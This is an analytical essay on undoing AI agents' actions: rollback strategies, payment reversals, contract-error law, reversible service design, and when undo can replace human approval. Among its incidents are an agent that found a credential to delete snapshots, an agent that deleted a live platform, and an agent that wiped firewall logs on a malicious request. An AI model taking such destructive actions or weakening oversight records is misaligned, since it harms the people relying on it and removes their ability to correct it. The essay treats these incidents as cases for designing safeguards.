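The last column gives the paper's central proposition, that these costs come from the actions available to the agent, not from the method that chooses among them. This follows directly from the definitions, so it is hard to dispute, but it applies only once the agent has acted. A good planner can avoid the cost by asking about the venue before sending anything. Zhai and colleagues themselves recommend leaving irreversible steps until late and building ways to compensate into the services that agents use.

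### Rolling back only as far as necessary

Zhai and colleagues also propose a rule for how far back an agent should go. The agent finds its earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instruction. It reverses or compensates for that action and everything after it, as far as possible, and keeps all the earlier work.

They tested the rule on three simulated jobs of 12 to 15 steps each: planning an event, arranging travel and publishing a report. As soon as the agent took its first compensable or irreversible action, the user sent an instruction that contradicted it. A language model then scored the outcome from 1 to 5. The table gives averages from the main experiment, which had 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3.

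| Response to the new instruction | Quality | Steps wasted | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll back to the conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 | 136,800 |
| Undo everything and start again | 3.17 | 11.41 | 116,600 |
| Carry on with the new instruction added | 2.78 | 0 | 137,000 |
| Ignore the new instruction | 1.99 | 0 | 110,000 |
| Know the instruction from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 77,100 |

Rolling back to the conflict wasted 14.6 times fewer steps than starting again, with no significant difference in quality, but it used 17% more tokens. Much of the reduction in wasted steps follows from the design of the test, because the instruction always contradicted the action that the agent had just taken, so there was rarely more than one step to discard. The tools were also simulated, so no real customer had to accept a correction.

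### Problems with the definitions

In ordinary usage, an action is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Marking an invoice as cancelled is idempotent, but it still changes the invoice the first time. Zhai and colleagues use the ordinary definition in their formula for the idempotent class, but their description and examples cover only actions that change nothing. A developer who followed the formula could treat "cancel invoice" as an action that never needs undoing. "No change" would be a safer name for the class.

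An action with an exact inverse can still have lasting effects. If an agent saves a list of salaries in a shared folder and deletes it a minute later, the folder is restored, but a colleague who opened the list still knows what everyone earns. Whether an action should be classed as reversible therefore depends on the circumstances as well as the tool. An agent can use the same tool to email its own user or 40 customers, and deleting a file is reversible only while someone has a copy.

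The definition of a compensable action also leaves open who must find the result acceptable. Zhai and colleagues judge the result by the user's new instructions, but a customer who has already paid a wrong bill may not agree that a corrected one is enough.

To compare whole tasks, they define a reversibility ratio:

*ρ* = tools in the idempotent and reversible classes ÷ all tools available for the task

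An agent with nine tools for reading data and one for making payments has a ratio of 0.9, whether it makes one payment or ten thousand. Zhai and colleagues use the ratio to derive that a run of *n* steps should contain on average at least (1 − *ρ*)*n* actions that are neither idempotent nor reversible. This holds only if the agent uses the tools for such actions at least in proportion to their number. Their own test doesn't meet that condition, because every job starts with eight idempotent or reversible steps. That leaves at most 7 of the 15 planned steps for other actions, yet at a ratio of 0.25 the formula gives a minimum average above 11. Counting calls would be more informative, although it would still give a $5 payment the same weight as one of $50,000.

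### Removing the object and removing its consequences

For most external effects, getting rid of the thing that the agent sent or published is easier than getting rid of its consequences.

**Email.** Gmail's "Undo send" holds a message for up to 30 seconds, and the user can cancel it before it is sent. Microsoft's Outlook can recall a delivered message from mailboxes within the sender's organisation, but not from an outside customer's mailbox. Neither feature affects what someone has already read. If a customer pays a wrong bill, the company still has to return the money, even if it could recall the email.

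**Software packages.** A coding agent might publish a faulty package on npm, the public registry from which developers install JavaScript code. npm lets the owner withdraw a new package within 72 hours if no other public package depends on it, and sets stricter conditions after that. Withdrawal prevents new installations but leaves the copies already on other people's machines. It can also break other software. In 2016, a developer withdrew an 11-line package called left-pad, and many projects that relied on it could not be built until npm restored it. Publishing a corrected version and marking the old one as faulty is often safer.

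If an agent publishes a password, deleting the file that contained it isn't enough, because someone may have copied it. The company can make the leaked password useless by replacing it, but must also check what anyone did with it before then.

**Leaked personal data.** A company can't replace a customer's home address or medical history after a leak. It can delete its own copy and ask others to delete theirs, but it can't confirm that every copy is gone. Under the GDPR, it normally has 72 hours after discovering the leak to report it to the regulator, and it must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. The warning lets them protect themselves, for instance by watching for fraud. The disclosure itself can't be undone, even if the agent only set a "shared" flag that it could later unset.

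**Public posts.** An account owner can delete a post within seconds, but not other people's screenshots of it. The owner may be able to ask other sites to take down copies. Under US copyright law, a platform that receives a valid notice has to remove the material promptly to keep its protection from liability. If the person who posted the copy objects, the platform restores it after 10 to 14 business days unless the copyright owner sues. This procedure can remove a copied photo or document, but not bare facts, such as a customer's debts, because copyright doesn't cover them.

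Restoring a setting may not undo the physical effects of changing it. If an agent switches off a warehouse freezer, switching it back on restores the setting exactly, but the food may have thawed by then, and a log of the old setting can't reverse that.

### Getting a payment back

A customer who paid by card can ask the bank that issued the card for a chargeback. The bank takes the money back through the card network, and the merchant can contest this with evidence. If the two sides' banks can't agree, the network can decide. For credit cards, US law gives the customer 60 days from the first statement that shows an error to report it in writing, and the bank at most 90 days to resolve the complaint. The networks' rules often allow customers longer. If the customer wins, the merchant usually takes on the loss and pays a fee, and may not get the goods back.

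Chargebacks work better for stolen cards and missing parcels than for agents' mistakes. Suppose a customer asks a shopping agent for a printer cartridge, and it buys the wrong model. The shop charged the right price and delivered what the agent ordered, and the customer can hardly call the charge unauthorised after giving the agent the card and telling it to buy a cartridge. If the agent broke a spending limit, the customer has a better argument but may struggle to prove it. *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (PYMNTS, 2026) points out that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. *Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026) describes the legal protections as murky.

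Instant bank transfers are harder to reverse. In the US, transfers through the two main instant-payment systems, FedNow and RTP, are final. The sender's bank can ask for the money back, but the recipient's bank doesn't have to return it. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse up to £85,000 to most consumers tricked by fraudsters into making such transfers, with the sending and receiving banks sharing the cost. The rule doesn't cover someone whose agent overpaid the right supplier. US rules on who bears losses may change. The Uniform Law Commission's *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)* (2026) announces a joint review of losses from fraudulent cheques and wire transfers, but doesn't mention honest mistakes.

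On most blockchains, no bank or network operator can reverse a transfer. In February 2026, a trading agent called Lobstar Wilde sent all its holdings of a cryptocurrency token to a stranger on the social network X who had asked for a small donation. In a post reproduced by ForkLog (2026), the agent wrote that it had meant to send four dollars. Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, reports that it sent 1,000 times the intended number of tokens, worth about $250,000. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) puts the value at $441,000.

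The accounts also disagree about the cause. The OECD's machine-written summary attributes it to a misreading of the request, Sikder to a software bug, and the observers cited in Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent 53M LOBSTAR* to a decimal or interface error. Whatever the cause, the owner could recover the tokens only if the recipient sent them back, willingly or under a court order.

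The recipient soon sold some of the tokens for about $40,000, according to Whale Alert. Each sale makes recovery harder, because the law may protect the new owner. A new article of the US commercial code lets people who buy certain digital assets in good faith rely on the deal as final, according to Citizen Portal's summary of a hearing in Alaska. In rare cases, a blockchain's users have agreed to change the ledger itself. Most Ethereum users did so in 2016 to return stolen funds, but some refused and kept using the old version.

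### Mistaken deals and the law

Even if a payment can't be reversed, the buyer may be able to cancel the contract behind it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, 49 US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. Under the act, an agent can bind its user to a contract that no person has reviewed.

Section 10 of the act provides a narrow way out, which the Arizona Legislature's *44-7010. Effect of change or error* reproduces in almost the same words. Suppose someone shopping on an automated website types 1,000 chairs instead of 100. They can cancel the order if they meet all of these conditions:

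1. They made the error themselves, as an individual dealing with the other side's automated system.
2. That system gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error.
3. On learning of the error, they promptly tell the seller about it and explain that they didn't mean to be bound.
4. They take reasonable steps to return whatever they received, or to destroy it if the seller asks.
5. They haven't used it or benefited from it.

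The fifth condition rules out most purchases of information. According to the act's official comment, having had access to the information counts as a benefit, so a buyer can't cancel the purchase by deleting the file.

If the customer's own agent types 1,000 by mistake, section 10 probably doesn't help. According to the official comment, this part of the section covers only errors by individuals, and an agent's errors fall under any agreed security procedure, the contract and the general law of mistake. The Future of Privacy Forum reads the section more broadly, as letting people cancel an agent's purchases if they had no chance to correct an error. The wording fits the official comment's reading better. A user who mistypes an instruction to a shop's own purchasing agent might have a stronger case, because that agent belongs to "another person".

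A seller can avoid section 10 by showing the customer a confirmation page. It isn't clear whether this works if the customer's agent clicks "confirm" without the customer seeing the page. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) calls the effects of these rules largely untested. It suggests that an agent's purchase might not be final until the user has had a reasonable time to review it, which would leave sellers unsure when to ship.

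Companies that offer shopping agents can't remove the section 10 right through their terms of service. The Future of Privacy Forum describes how they reduce the risk with confirmation prompts, alerts and spending limits. Many also disclaim responsibility for purchases, although a court might refuse to enforce terms that put every loss on the user.

New US legislation doesn't appear imminent. Chargeflow (2026), which handles chargebacks for merchants, reports that Federal Trade Commission head Andrew Ferguson said in September 2026 that it was not the time for new laws on agents. Ferguson also said that audit trails show what really happened, so a customer with a log of their instructions may have a stronger case in a dispute.

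### Unexpected actions between businesses

The United Nations' trade law commission has written a model law that deals with agents' mistakes more directly. Article 7 attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system, even if the outcome was unexpected (UNCITRAL, 2025). An optional article 8 stops the other party from relying on the action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that the user didn't expect it.

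Suppose the company's agent offers 50 chairs for $54 instead of $5,400. A buyer should recognise this as a mistake, so the company could probably refuse to deliver. If the agent instead orders 500 chairs at the usual price when the company needed 50, the supplier may have no reason to suspect a mistake. The company would then have to keep the chairs or negotiate. The model law has no force until a country enacts it, and a country can leave out article 8.

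Companies can also agree in advance on how to handle erroneous or unexpected transactions. UNCITRAL mentions trading platforms whose rules allow them to reverse erroneous trades. For other business contracts, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers draft terms, which the European Law Institute has not yet approved. Under these terms, each company normally bears the legal effects of its own agent's actions, with four possible exceptions for unexpected actions. The simplest releases the company automatically. The other three require it to notify the other side promptly, and one of these also requires the other side's agreement. A company that reviews its agent's orders once a month would struggle to give prompt notice. The terms bind only the companies that sign them, so they don't affect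 a third party who has since bought the goods.

| Route | Who decides | Time limit | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| US credit-card dispute | The card issuer, then the network if the banks disagree | 60 days from the first statement showing the error, often longer under network rules | Usually the merchant, if the customer wins |
| Return of an instant payment | The recipient and their bank | None, because the sender has no right to a return | The sender, if they refuse |
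| US copyright takedown | The platform, then a court if the owner sues | After an objection, the owner has 10 to 14 business days to sue | Each side pays its own costs at first |
| Section 10 | The individual, or a court if the seller disagrees | Promptly after learning of the error | The seller loses the sale |
| UNCITRAL's article 8, where enacted | A court or arbitrator, if the parties disagree | None stated | The party that can't rely on the action, subject to other law |
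| Draft contract terms that need agreement | Both companies together | Prompt notice | The agent's user, unless both agree otherwise |

### Services built for reversal

All of these routes begin after the damage. Mraz and colleagues argue that outside services should instead let agents make changes that don't count until later. Most services assume clients who make few requests and mean nearly all of them, whereas agents explore, send many requests at once and abandon much of what they start. The proposal has five parts:

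1. The service accepts an identifier for the agent's whole task, passes it on to any other services involved, and can reverse everything connected with it.
2. Each change either stays tentative until the agent confirms it or comes with a compensating action.
3. The agent can make a change depend on what it has read, such as booking a room only if the price is still $200.
4. The service declares whether each operation only reads data, is safe to repeat or is reversible, and identifies the inverse.
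5. The service offers cheap branches, so that several agents can each experiment on a private copy and merge the results.

Tentative changes follow a pattern called try-confirm-cancel. Suppose an agent needs a venue and a caterer for a company dinner. It asks both to hold the date. If both can, it confirms both bookings. If the caterer is busy, it cancels the hold on the venue, and neither business charges anything. Hotels do something similar when they reserve an amount on a guest's card and collect it later.

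Mraz and colleagues leave open how long a service should keep a hold. An agent's task may last for hours, and a hold that expires too soon can cause the problem it was meant to prevent. If the agent confirms the venue and then finds that the caterer's hold has expired, the company has booked a venue without a caterer.

Long holds cost the provider money. If ten agents each hold five venues while they compare prices, they take 50 evenings off the market to arrange ten dinners, and the venues may turn away customers who were ready to pay. A venue could charge a deposit for each hold, but then trying out options would no longer be free. Regulators sometimes require a grace period. US airlines, for example, must let customers who book at least a week before departure either hold a fare for 24 hours or cancel within 24 hours without penalty.

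Providers may have other reasons to refuse. A payment company can't promise to reverse a transfer that the banks treat as final. A private copy of a booking system could expose other customers' details. A provider that declares an operation reversible may face claims if the reversal fails. MCP already lets a service label its tools as read-only, destructive or safe to repeat, but under its specification, developers should not rely on those labels unless they trust the server.

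A provider may also refuse to deal with agents. Patel's *AI Agents Are Starting to Act Inside the Transaction* describes a preliminary ruling from March 2026 in Amazon's case against Perplexity, whose shopping agent used Amazon's site with its users' permission. The court held that a user's permission doesn't override a merchant's express ban. If that view prevails, a shop that gains little from agents can exclude them, and the services most likely to offer ways to undo agents' actions will be those that want agents' business.

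## Can undo replace approval in advance?

Many harnesses ask a person before the agent runs a command or sends a message. This slows the agent down, and someone has to read each request. If people can reverse a mistake afterwards, asking beforehand may seem unnecessary. The argument for letting agents act without asking rests on five premises:

1. Most actions that agents take are reversible.
2. Someone notices a mistake while it is still reversible.
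3. Restoring the earlier state works and costs little.
4. The agent can't disable or misuse the undo.
5. People check the agent's work as carefully as they would without an undo.

A simple calculation shows what is at stake. Asking first is worthwhile when

*q* × *p* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the action is a mistake, and *q* is the chance that the reviewer spots the mistake. *L* is the loss if the mistake goes ahead, including the cost of reversing it, and *c* is the cost of asking.

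Suppose 2% of the invoice agent's actions are mistakes, a clerk spots half of them, and each approval request takes $3 of the clerk's time. Asking for approval then saves an average of 1% of *L*, the cost of a mistake, per request, so it is worthwhile only if a mistake would cost more than $300. Restoring a script from a checkpoint costs far less than that, while sending wrong bills to 40 customers could cost far more. Undo weakens the case for asking by lowering *L*, but only if it works when someone needs it.

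### How many actions are irreversible

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that only 0.8% of agents' actions are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The researchers randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from the service through which other companies' software uses Claude. Claude classified each call, using the instructions and conversation that led up to it. For privacy reasons, the researchers couldn't read the calls, but they checked the classifications against internal data where possible.

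The sample includes calls that only read data. If 80% of the calls changed nothing, for example, irreversible actions would make up 4% of the rest. Jobs with many small steps, such as repeated file edits, also count for more than jobs that need a single call. Software development accounted for nearly half the sample, and developers can often reverse an edit with Git. The researchers couldn't tell real actions from tests, so some of the irreversible actions may never have happened.

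Whether a call's effects can be undone may not be clear from the call alone. A request to delete a storage volume looks the same whether or not the provider keeps a copy. If one call runs a script that sends 40 emails, the emails count as one irreversible action at most.

Even if 0.8% is accurate, it amounts to about 8,000 irreversible actions in the sample. At that rate, an agent that makes 200 calls in a job would average 1.6 irreversible actions. If they occurred at random, the chance of at least one in a job would be 1 − 0.992²⁰⁰, or about 80%. In practice they probably cluster in certain kinds of work, such as answering customers, which means many jobs would have none and others would have dozens.

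Because the share is low, a company could require approval for irreversible actions without asking very often. A clerk would review about 8 of every 1,000 calls. But software would have to recognise those 8. If it missed a tenth of them and wrongly flagged 2% of the other calls, the clerk would get about 27 requests, 20 of them unnecessary, and roughly one irreversible action would go ahead without review.

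### Whether anyone notices in time

*The Kore.ai Agent Productivity Index 2026* (2026) reports a survey of 408 IT and engineering leaders at companies that run agents. Half said their companies detect agent malfunctions within one to four hours, and a third said it takes four to eight. Most retention windows last at least a day, so these delays would usually leave time to recover the data.

However, people can report only the failures they know about. The most common ways to detect failures were live dashboards (39%) and automatic alerts (29%), which are better at catching crashes than wrong invoice totals. Another 15% of respondents said they mainly rely on users to report problems. And 70% had been unable to identify which agent caused a failure, which makes it harder to work out when the damage began and which version to restore.

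Checks on an agent's finished work may be much less frequent. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singapore government agency, describes how the software company Dayos uses an agent for internal IT requests. The agent handles 60% of them, including password resets and access requests, without an engineer. The requester confirms the agent's proposal, and a reviewer audits a selection of cases every two weeks.

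If the requester doesn't notice a mistake, it could be two weeks old when the audit finds it, and the audit may never cover that case. A company that checked its database this way would need to keep enough history to cover those two weeks plus the time to investigate. Neon's default of one day would be far too short.

According to IMDA, errors in these requests cause no lasting damage because every action is reversible. That is doubtful for access requests, because withdrawing someone's access doesn't affect what they have already read.

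### What the 79% survey shows about cost

Wu and colleagues cite a finding that 79% of survey respondents had reversed an agent's action and 42% had lost revenue. Their source appears to be the Kore.ai survey, which the research firm Propeller Insights carried out in May 2026, according to the press release, *New Kore.ai Survey* (2026). Kore.ai paid for the survey and sells software for building and controlling agents.

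Kore.ai's press release gives 79% as the share of respondents who have had to reverse an agent's action, but its index gives it as the share of agents' consequential actions that needed reversing. The press release is more likely to be right, because the index's notes define its percentages as shares of respondents, and few companies would keep an agent if they had to reverse four out of five of its consequential actions. If only the 82% who reported consequential actions answered the question, about 65% of all respondents have had to reverse an agent's action.

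The sample covers only US companies that already use agents. Their size is listed as at least 2,000 employees in the press release but 1,001 to 5,000 in the index. The margin of error in the press release is 3 percentage points, but even a random sample of 408 people would have a margin of 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 408), or about 4.9 points.

Of those who had reversed an action, 93% called it disruptive and either "moderately" or "very" costly, according to Bhandari (2026) in *Are your AI agents production-ready?*. Bhandari says a reversal often involves finding out what happened, tracing the affected systems, undoing the action, checking for further effects and telling the people concerned. Restoring a snapshot in milliseconds speeds up only the undoing.

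Full recovery from an agent's failure took up to an hour for 24% of respondents, one to four hours for 46%, and longer for the other 30%. If two people each spend three hours on a reversal at $60 an hour, it costs $360, which is more than the $300 above which asking for approval first is worthwhile in the invoice example.

The 42% figure covers revenue lost to agent failures in general, so it doesn't show whether reversals worked. In the same survey, 91% said safeguards were in place before the agent acted, but Kore.ai doesn't specify which ones, so this doesn't show whether approval would have prevented the mistakes. The survey is reasonable evidence that reversals are common and take real work at these companies, but not of how often agents make mistakes or how much data people recovered.

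Customer Experience Dive reports that three quarters of the enterprises Sinch surveyed had "rolled back or shut down" a customer-facing agent. Here the phrase means that they withdrew the agent itself, whether or not anyone reversed its actions.

### Who should control the undo

Anyone who has access to rollback tools can also do damage with them. Someone who restores an old copy of a database can erase colleagues' orders, bring back deleted personal data or restore an account that an administrator has closed. Someone who can delete snapshots can make every later mistake permanent, and an agent may find a credential for this on its own, as happened at PocketOS.

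Wu and colleagues show how the mismatches described earlier can defeat a security check. If someone restores a project's files from before a malware clean-up but keeps the agent's record of a clean scan, the agent may release the malware as safe. Rolling an agent back to before a payment may also let it reuse a one-time approval, so the list of used approvals has to be kept where a rollback can't change it.

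An agent may also destroy records because someone asks it to. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the US, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, gives the example of an agent that installs updates. A malicious employee asks it to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it.

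The agencies advise companies to keep agents from writing to logs or changing their own privileges, and to hold any request to delete logs until a person has approved it. The same reasoning applies to snapshots and backups. A company could divide the powers like this:

| Power | Who should hold it |
|---|---|
| Create checkpoints | The harness, with extra ones when the agent asks |
| Restore a private sandbox | The agent |
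| Restore data that other people use | The person responsible for the data |
| Delete snapshots or shorten the retention window | An administrator, with a second person's approval |
| Decide which actions need approval | The people who design or run the system |

This division can delay a repair. If only one administrator can restore the invoice database, a mistake made on Friday evening may last until Monday. The company can appoint a deputy to share this job and let any employee pause the agent, since pausing it doesn't discard anyone's work.

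### Whether undo makes people careless

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, argue for shared systems that can void or undo agents' actions, as banks already do with fraudulent payments. These would protect users when an agent malfunctions or an attacker takes it over. A messaging system's operator could withdraw a malicious message before it spread between agents. Two parties might also be more willing to let their agents trade if the deal would be reversed whenever a neutral third party found that one agent had manipulated the other.

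They also warn of moral hazard, which arises when people take less care because someone else bears the consequences of their mistakes. If rollbacks were readily available, developers would have less reason to build effective oversight tools, and users less reason to watch their agents. The burden would fall on whoever ran the rollback system.

Suppose each reversal costs a bank $400 and the customer nothing. With the figures from the invoice example, checking a payment first would save $4 on average for $3 of effort. But the customer would make that effort to save the bank money, so the customer has no reason to check.

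Chan and colleagues suggest making rollbacks available only to users who pay an insurance premium or part of the cost of each reversal. In this example, the customer's share would have to exceed $300 to make checking worthwhile. A charge that high could also discourage people from reporting mistakes. The problem is smaller when a company reverses its own agent's work, because the company bears the cost. The employee who skipped the check may not, however.

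The warning is a prediction. No experiment appears to have compared how carefully people supervise an agent with and without an undo.

The closest evidence is Anthropic's data on Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for new users.

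Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each action to watching and stepping in. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. Both new and experienced users have Claude Code's rewind command, so the figures can't show what effect undo had. Watching gives little protection against a deletion that takes a few seconds.

### Approvals fail too

Approval in advance can also fail. Chan and colleagues expect people to ignore warnings that are too frequent or too complicated, just as most people skip terms of service. According to IMDA, continuous oversight can lead to automation bias, a tendency to trust an automated system without checking it. The founder of DataTalks.Club let Claude run the command that deleted the live platform.

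In the invoice example, if the clerk gets so many requests that they spot only 5% of mistakes instead of 50%, asking for approval is worthwhile only when a mistake would cost more than $3,000. A company can check for this problem by tracking how often reviewers reject requests and how long they take, as IMDA suggests. A reviewer who approves 500 requests in a row, spending two seconds on each, probably isn't reading them.

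Anthropic argues that rules requiring approval for every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic benefits commercially if its agents need fewer approvals, but the argument is sound for actions that do little harm. The argument is much weaker for the few irreversible actions, because reviewers would have more time for each if they were asked only about those.

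### When an agent can act without asking

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise organisations to classify agents' actions by reversibility as well as by likelihood and potential impact. They want a person to approve high-impact actions in advance, and they list system resets and the deletion of critical records among the steps that need a check. For now, they recommend using agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data, and putting reversibility ahead of efficiency.

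IMDA recommends approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions. It notes that a change may be hard to reverse if it creates an obligation, such as a contract. Dayos scores each type of IT request by how much harm a mistake would do, whether the action is reversible, and whether a person could realistically review each step:

| Share of requests | Harm and reversibility | What the agent may do |
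|---|---|---|
| 60% | Low harm, fully reversible | Act once the requester confirms |
| 30% | Moderate harm, partly reversible | Propose a fix for an engineer to approve |
| 10% | High harm, limited reversibility | Nothing |

Undo can therefore replace approval in advance only in limited cases. An agent can reasonably act without asking if a mistake would do little harm before someone found it, and if a tested restore could then reverse all its effects at low cost. Someone must be responsible for checking the agent's work often enough to find mistakes before the saved copies expire, and the agent must not be able to delete those copies. Ideally, whoever skips the checks should bear the cost of the reversal.

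Under this rule, the invoice agent could edit the script without asking, because a checkpoint would restore the old version. It could move the folder to the trash if it had no permission to empty it and someone reviewed its deletions each week. It would run the script on a branch of the database and ask the accountant to check the new totals before changing the live rows. It would keep the 40 emails as drafts until someone approved them.

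The whole job would then need two approvals. Both would come after the agent had produced something to inspect, so the accountant could spot the wrong tax rate before any customer received a bill.
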